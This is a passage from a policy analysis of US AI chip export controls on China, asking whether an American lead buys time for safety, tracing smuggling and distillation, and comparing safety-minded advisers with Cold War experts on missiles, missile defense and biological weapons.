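The most prominent supporter with a background in AI safety is a company executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger published an article calling for stronger controls. Pottinger, a well-known China hawk, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. After DeepSeek released R1 later that month, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago."

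He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. American companies would certainly have them. If China had them too, it could put more of its talent into military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

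Amodei said he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that the goal was to keep authoritarian governments from "gaining military dominance." But he never argued in the essay that a lead would give American companies time to be careful, and a China hawk could have written nearly all of it. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized the choice he offered as "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI." That is a little unfair to his point about sharing the benefits, but it reasonably describes how an outsider would hear the argument.

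### Whether a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the safety argument for a large American lead. If American laboratories are a year ahead, they can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, but they can't if they are only two months ahead.

Supporters also want fewer developers to reach dangerous capabilities, since each one adds another chance of an accident or theft. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk of at least one disaster would be about 10 percent with two developers and about 26 percent with six. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which can be emailed abroad, because chips are physical and few factories can make the best ones. However, Chinese companies give away many of their best models. If a single Chinese laboratory reached a dangerous capability and published the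 weights, everyone would have access to it, so the controls have to hold back all of China's laboratories to have much effect.

The argument about time depends on enmity as well as the size of the lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the trailing team's enmity. The trailing team's enmity matters because a team that could live with losing has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader. If the United States leads by 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

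If chip controls widen the lead to 0.3 and China's enmity does not rise, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If the controls also persuade China that an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, its enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. In this example, the controls reduce the risk only if Chinese enmity stays below 0.75. The model is crude, but it includes the main point on which supporters and opponents disagree, which is whether the controls affect China's capability more than its hostility.

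Chip controls also do nothing to widen an American company's lead over other American companies, which are often closer rivals than China.

### The case against the controls

Critics say the controls show China that the United States means to hold it back. The American law firm Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) similarly described them to clients as reflecting a new approach to "technology containment." Containment was also the name of American policy toward the Soviet Union. A goal of the largest possible lead has no stopping point, so Beijing can't assume that Washington will ever consider the restrictions sufficient.

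The controls also encourage China to replace American suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls made limited progress toward their goals but "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive for self-reliance.

China has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets. A safety-minded official can't count on keeping export controls that the US is willing to trade away.

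Others dispute Amodei's hope for a world with one AI superpower. One critic in the effective altruism movement noted that scholars have argued for decades about whether a single dominant power makes the world more stable. A country with a short lead might feel pressure to use it, by force if necessary, before its rivals caught up. The critic also thought Americans had reacted to DeepSeek's nationality and paid too little attention to its decision to give away a powerful model, which would be a safety problem whatever country it came from. But the critic saw no contradiction between export controls and cooperation with China.

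The record on talks supports that last view. The Geneva talks and the Lima agreement of 2024 both took place while the controls were in force, and the remote-access rule came out in the same month as Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails". The controls may have narrowed or delayed these agreements, but they did not prevent them.

### What happened to Chinese capability

In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had perhaps 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the leading American companies had, and he expected export controls to widen the gap greatly. Lin Junyang of Alibaba later put the American advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times. These are estimates by different people about different companies, but they clearly suggest that the gap has grown.

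The gap between American and Chinese models has not grown with the gap in chips. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. In April 2026 Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind, and by November two House committees had found a lag of about five months in cyberattack ability. So the controls, along with much greater American spending, seem to have produced a large gap in chips but a fairly small one in model ability. Without the controls, the gap in ability might have closed entirely, though nobody can check that. Still, a five-month lead would leave little time for caution.

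*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, is part of the explanation. It still takes chips, but it saves much of the research, and export rules on hardware can't stop it because the answers are only text. It helps a developer keep up with the leader but is a poor way to overtake it. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists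 unauthorized distillation among the subjects the two committees investigated.

Smuggling has been harder to prevent than Amodei expected. He wrote that a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would find it hard to hide even $10 billion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, though only some of those chips may have reached China. Megaspeed also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which did not require moving chips into China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about where servers were going, and Malaysia is investigating too (Newsday, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned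 as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. He told senators on December 3 that he now believes smuggling is happening, but said Nvidia had complied with the rules.

Chinese chip production is harder to judge. In their January 2025 article, Amodei and Pottinger called Huawei's Ascend chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's and doubted that China could make enough of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts think Huawei made the chips at Chinese plants that BIS knew about but had not restricted. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) described China as apparently making breakthroughs that Washington had long tried to block. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some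 of the American chips they could get. After Washington approved the H20, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. It probably would not have done this if it believed it was months from losing a race to AGI.

### Whether anyone used the lead to slow down

About five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, Zhipu's downloadable model matched it at cyberattacks. In those months, software makers could look for flaws before everyone had access to such a tool. This is the best recent evidence that a lead gives people time to prepare, and if chip controls account for even two of the five months, they did some good. But Anthropic delayed a release, which is a smaller step than slowing the development of stronger models.

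The government has made no such use of the lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, requires exporters to show that these sales will not delay any American order and to keep them to at most half of what they ship to American customers. These conditions protect the speed of American development. The bureau could have given priority to American buyers who test their models for dangerous behavior, but it did not.

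### What the controls did to race framing

The controls had a clearer effect on how both governments talk about AI. They led Beijing to treat chips as something close to an emergency, although China has not announced a race to AGI. Washington has treated each loophole as a reason for another restriction, extending controls from chips to equipment and then to rented computing. In 2026 the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) described a bipartisan Senate bill as intended to lock China out of the market for advanced chipmaking.

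Supporters of the controls can also read almost any news as a reason to keep them. Amodei took DeepSeek's mix of chips as proof that the controls were working, because without them the company would have had only the best chips. He also took DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten the controls. Both inferences are defensible, but when the main question is how far behind China is, few answers favor relaxing them.

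The rhetoric does not depend on safety-minded insiders. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, said that the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Insiders did not create the emergency procedures either. Under a law that Congress passed in 2018, BIS put the January and November 2026 rules into force without the usual advance notice and public comment.

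Trump's sales of H20 and H200 chips, however, suggest that he doesn't think these chips will decide the nation's survival. If he did, he probably wouldn't sell them for a share of the revenue. He also suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have put off restricting Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trade interests and diplomacy have partly returned chips to normal politics, and concern about AI safety played no visible part in that change.

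### The official reasons

| Rule | Main reasons that officials gave |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chinese military power, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance |
| October 2023 | Chinese military modernization |
| January 2025 | Diversion to rivals, weapons made by non-experts, harm without malicious intent, and American leadership |
| January 2026 | American technological superiority |
| November 2026 | Evasion of earlier controls, and Chinese training of advanced models |

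The 2022 and 2023 rules concern what the Chinese state might do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), for example, has the stated aim of keeping China from getting technology to modernize its armed forces. Accidents and loss of control are not among the main reasons for either rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, warned that AI could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It also quoted Biden's 2024 memorandum on harm that could occur "even without malicious intent." But its main measures limited who could buy chips and required secure storage for model weights. Those measures protect against theft and misuse, but they would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

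The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025, the month most companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce that rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement to prevent circumvention. Johnson connects the replacement to growing fear of hacking and biological weapons, but the passage he quotes from it is about stopping rival countries' companies from training advanced models.

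Safety reasons therefore appeared in the official justification for only one rule, which the next administration abandoned. The restrictions on China survived because they had other supporters. Insiders may have helped to design those restrictions, but someone who cared only about beating China would have wanted nearly the same ones, so it is impossible to tell from the rules alone how much the insiders mattered. A provision that only safety advocates wanted, such as a requirement that American companies use some of their lead for testing, would have been better evidence of the insiders' influence, but none of the five rules includes one among its main measures.

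## Cold War advisers who fed or slowed an arms race

Hardly any of the memos in which safety-minded insiders advise on AI are public. But the US government has declassified many similar papers from the Cold War, when mathematicians, physicists and biologists who feared a catastrophe advised the security establishment. Those papers show that experts helped to justify a missile build-up, limit missile defenses and end the American biological weapons program.

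### The missile gap

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, feared a surprise attack. In the early 1950s the United States relied on Strategic Air Command bombers to deter the Soviet Union, and most of them stood in the open on a limited number of bases. Wohlstetter argued that only the bombers that survived an attack could deter one. If Soviet planners thought they could destroy nearly all of them on the ground, they might strike first in a crisis, and American leaders who knew this might strike before them. Protecting the bombers would remove both sides' reasons to strike first. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) quotes the writer Fred Kaplan, who called vulnerability a "virtual obsession" of RAND's analysts.

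The idea reached President Eisenhower through a panel that began in 1957 by studying how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. More than ninety people worked on it, including bankers, engineers and university scientists. Most people called it the Gaither committee, after its first chairman, a lawyer who had helped found RAND.

The committee, officially the Security Resources Panel (1957), gave deterrence priority over shelters. It wanted perhaps 500 bombers able to take off before an attack arrived, with the others dispersed and under cover. It also wanted an initial force of 600 American intercontinental missiles instead of 80. These and related measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Adding fallout shelters and better air defenses would bring the total to $44 billion. The whole defense budget was then $38 billion a year.

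The number of Soviet missiles strongly affected how many American bombers on the ground would survive an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the bombers stand on 50 bases and each Soviet missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If the Soviet Union fires 25 missiles at 25 different bases, about 37 bases survive. If it fires 150, three at each base, only about 6 survive. Bombers that can take off in time survive either attack, so keeping them on alert makes sense however many missiles the Soviet Union has. The case for the 600 missiles depended much more on the estimate of Soviet missiles, because the panel wanted them "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability." Soviet leaders would also see them as a force for destroying Soviet bombers on the ground.

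The panel admitted it had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do, but thought the Soviets had probably overtaken the United States in developing intercontinental missiles. It also found "no evidence" in Soviet policy since 1945 to refute the conclusion that Moscow's intentions were expansionist. The panel put the burden of proof on people who were less worried, as Michael Kuiken did on Chinese AI in 2024.

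The panel had excellent access to Eisenhower, who met its members on November 4, 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he thought American forces were stronger than the panel had indicated, partly because overseas bases let the bombers disperse. He mentioned proposals for "a Manhattan project for missiles," but his advisers had twice told him that taking the work away from the armed services would delay it.

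Three days later the panel presented its report to the National Security Council. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Eisenhower warned against both panic and complacency. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its height. He feared that heavy spending on arms and shelters would leave too little for the economic and political contest. Eisenhower sent the recommendations to the departments for comment, and the council ordered further reports on defense, retaliation and shelters throughout 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

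The advisers then lost control of their advice when newspapers published much of the secret report. Vice President Nixon complained that the published accounts were far worse than the original. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the country was falling behind in missiles. Garrison Lovely recalled this "missile gap" when he criticized the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

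American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the missile gap. The table combines the 1960 forecasts in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) with the revised forecasts in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
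|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate because it would have operated most of the missiles that the estimate justified. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimate suited them too.

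Satellite photographs did much to settle the argument. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, examined some in January 1961 and could not find the large Soviet launchers, according to Military Wiki. By September the agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. The panel was right that the Soviet Union could build such weapons but wrong to assume it would build them as fast as possible. Later intelligence supported the new estimate. In October 1963 analysts put the number of operational launchers at 105 to 120, according to the Office of the Historian.

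Better intelligence did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine missiles. The Soviet Union really had been far behind, but it built quickly and had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

The United States would probably have built a large missile force without Wohlstetter or the Gaither committee. Sputnik had frightened the public, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. Wohlstetter and the committee helped to make the arsenal larger by giving the build-up a respectable reason and a number to aim for. They also deserve some credit for the alert bombers, protected silos and submarines that made the arsenal safer from attack and a surprise attack less tempting.

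### The treaty on missile defenses

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, presented the Gaither committee's case for stronger air and missile defenses to the National Security Council. But working on the study changed his mind. Adler quotes him as saying he became convinced that no defense could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the American effort. He joined the scientists and strategists who were developing the theory of arms control.

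Adler calls this group an *epistemic community*, a network of experts whom officials trust on a subject and who share values, ideas about cause and effect, and a policy goal. The group was an alliance of factions. Some members wanted complete disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure. Others, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, thought the right weapons in the right numbers could keep the peace. All the factions feared a nuclear war that neither superpower intended.

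The advisers' least intuitive conclusion was that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous. Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and A also has 200 interceptors that can each stop one missile. The interceptors are nearly useless if B attacks first with all 1,000 missiles. But if A attacks first and destroys 800 of B's missiles, A can stop the 200 that remain. B's leaders know this, so they build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner. If both countries give up missile defenses, each can still retaliate and has less reason to build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner.

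Many senior officers found this theory odd, since it seemed to imply that the United States should leave Soviet forces alone and its own cities exposed. But the experts could bypass them by advising the president directly. After Sputnik, Eisenhower had set up a White House science advisory committee that included Wiesner, whom Kennedy later made his science adviser.

The ideas also had to reach Moscow. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and at official talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958. The Western experts in Geneva often naively expected to persuade their counterparts by logic alone. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American case against missile defense, and his country was building a system around Moscow. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side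 to two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece. They reduced the limit to one area each in 1974.

Adler argues that American experts developed the ideas, the American government based its negotiating position on them, and Soviet experts and leaders then adopted them. On this account, arms controllers changed what both governments thought was in their interest. The treaty's content supports this, because governments are reluctant to promise to leave most of their people undefended.

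Other explanations are less flattering to the scientists. Missile defenses were expensive and did not work well, so giving them up was a fairly small sacrifice. Moscow may also have feared losing a competition in defenses to American technology. Safeguard, the American system, survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin, and its supporters said that building it had brought the Soviets into negotiations. If they were right, the scientists who campaigned against Safeguard nearly lost the United States a bargaining chip.

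Without the arms control community, the two governments would probably still have made some agreement about missiles, since both wanted to save money. But they seem much less likely to have agreed to leave both populations open to attack without people who had spent a decade explaining why that could be safer.

The treaty slowed only part of the race. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but let both sides put several warheads on each missile, and warhead numbers rose sharply. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

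### The end of the American biological weapons program

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wanted every country to give up disease as a weapon. He had been a government consultant, but he turned down a post in the new Nixon administration in January 1969, according to the Meselson Archive. He was therefore an outside adviser for the most important decisions.

Meselson's access came through Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), they ran into each other at an airport and Kissinger asked for his views. The New York Times described them as close friends and neighbors. Meselson (1969) wrote, apparently to Kissinger, that he would have been glad if this were true but did not even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. He evidently did not need a close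 friendship with Kissinger to advise him privately.

According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, Meselson gave Kissinger studies showing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use to the United States. He also argued that smaller countries could acquire them as cheap weapons of mass destruction. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* describes how he deliberately turned scientific and ethical concerns into national security arguments. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons gained little from anthrax, and could lose a great deal if poorer enemies learned from its research how to use it. The decision to give up biological weapons was positive linkage, since it also protected other countries.

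On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons. He ordered the military to destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defenses such as vaccines, and he agreed to support a British draft of a treaty banning these weapons. Meselson recalled in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the president had "little hesitation." In his announcement, Nixon looked beyond the national interest and said that biological weapons could have "potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

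The government might well have renounced its offensive biological weapons program without Meselson. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons that spring. The Vietnam War had made the programs unpopular, and Britain was already working on its treaty. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes.

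The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for the decision on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon's announcement had left their status unclear. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger his paper *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970) and wrote in an accompanying letter that the country would lose "nothing of important value" by treating toxins as biological weapons. Nixon renounced them the next month. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits this to "one man." That is probably too simple, but Meselson did recommend the change shortly before Nixon made it.

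The Biological Weapons Convention, which also covered toxins, opened for signature in 1972 but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, helped administer it, and secretly enlarged its biological weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first found their explanation plausible. In 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program had existed, Meselson led a team to the city. The team later showed that the victims had been downwind of the site.

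Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States would end its own program. They assumed the Americans were cheating too, so American restraint did not reassure them. Still, the United States lost little by stopping, because its nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet attack and continuing would not have given Moscow a reason to stop.

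### Conditions for restraint, then and now

These three cases cannot show how often such advisers succeed, because they are not a fair sample. They are famous, well documented and make a useful contrast, while advisers whom everyone ignored left fewer traces. Other cases had worse outcomes, such as that of the atomic scientists who failed to get international control of the bomb. Hatz also cites a study of Leo Szilard, a physicist who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and whose success was at best limited or ambiguous. Four conditions still help explain why the outcomes of the three cases differed, but with more conditions than cases, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

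| Condition | Missile build-up | Missile defense treaty | Biological weapons | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable intelligence about the rival | Not until 1961 | Yes | No | Partly |
| Access to top officials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A counterpart on the other side | No | Yes | Mostly on paper | Partly |
| Little military value in what the country would give up | No | Fairly little | Yes | Only for some uses |

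Direct access to the White House did not determine whether advisers fed or slowed an arms race. The Gaither committee, which fed one, met the president in person, while Meselson worked through Kissinger. An insider who reaches the White House can make a good argument or a bad estimate more influential. People from institutes with AI safety funding had such access under Biden, but outsiders don't know whose technical advice Trump's Super Intelligence Force takes.

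Intelligence about Chinese AI is better in some ways than the Gaither committee's information about Soviet missiles. Satellites can photograph large data centers, and anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. But satellites can't detect better algorithms, and unreleased models may have capabilities that no outsider has seen. In 1957, the Soviet leaders' plans for what to build were the hardest thing to learn, and China's intentions are similarly hard to establish. Accurate intelligence also doesn't guarantee restraint, since the United States kept building missiles after the missile gap had disappeared.

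American and Chinese scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Trump and Xi have agreed on "joint guardrails." But besides contact, the missile defense treaty also required both governments to accept roughly the same theory of what made nuclear war less likely. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, argue that the nuclear powers agreed to limit the spread of the bomb only once each could destroy the other. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see a benefit in mutual restraint. Washington and Beijing do not yet share such an understanding, and neither is clearly defenseless against the other's AI.

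Meselson's argument that a weapon has little military value doesn't work for AI as a whole. Both governments expect AI to strengthen their armies and economies, so an adviser who asks them to give it up is in a much worse position than Meselson was. Limits on particular uses are more promising. Biden and Xi could agree in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither wanted to hand it to a machine. Meselson's argument also applies almost unchanged to AI models that would help amateurs make biological weapons. The United States and China already have powerful armies and gain little from such models, while a terrorist group could gain a great deal. But a government could break a promise not to build these models, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and training a model in secret would be easier than hiding an anthrax factory.
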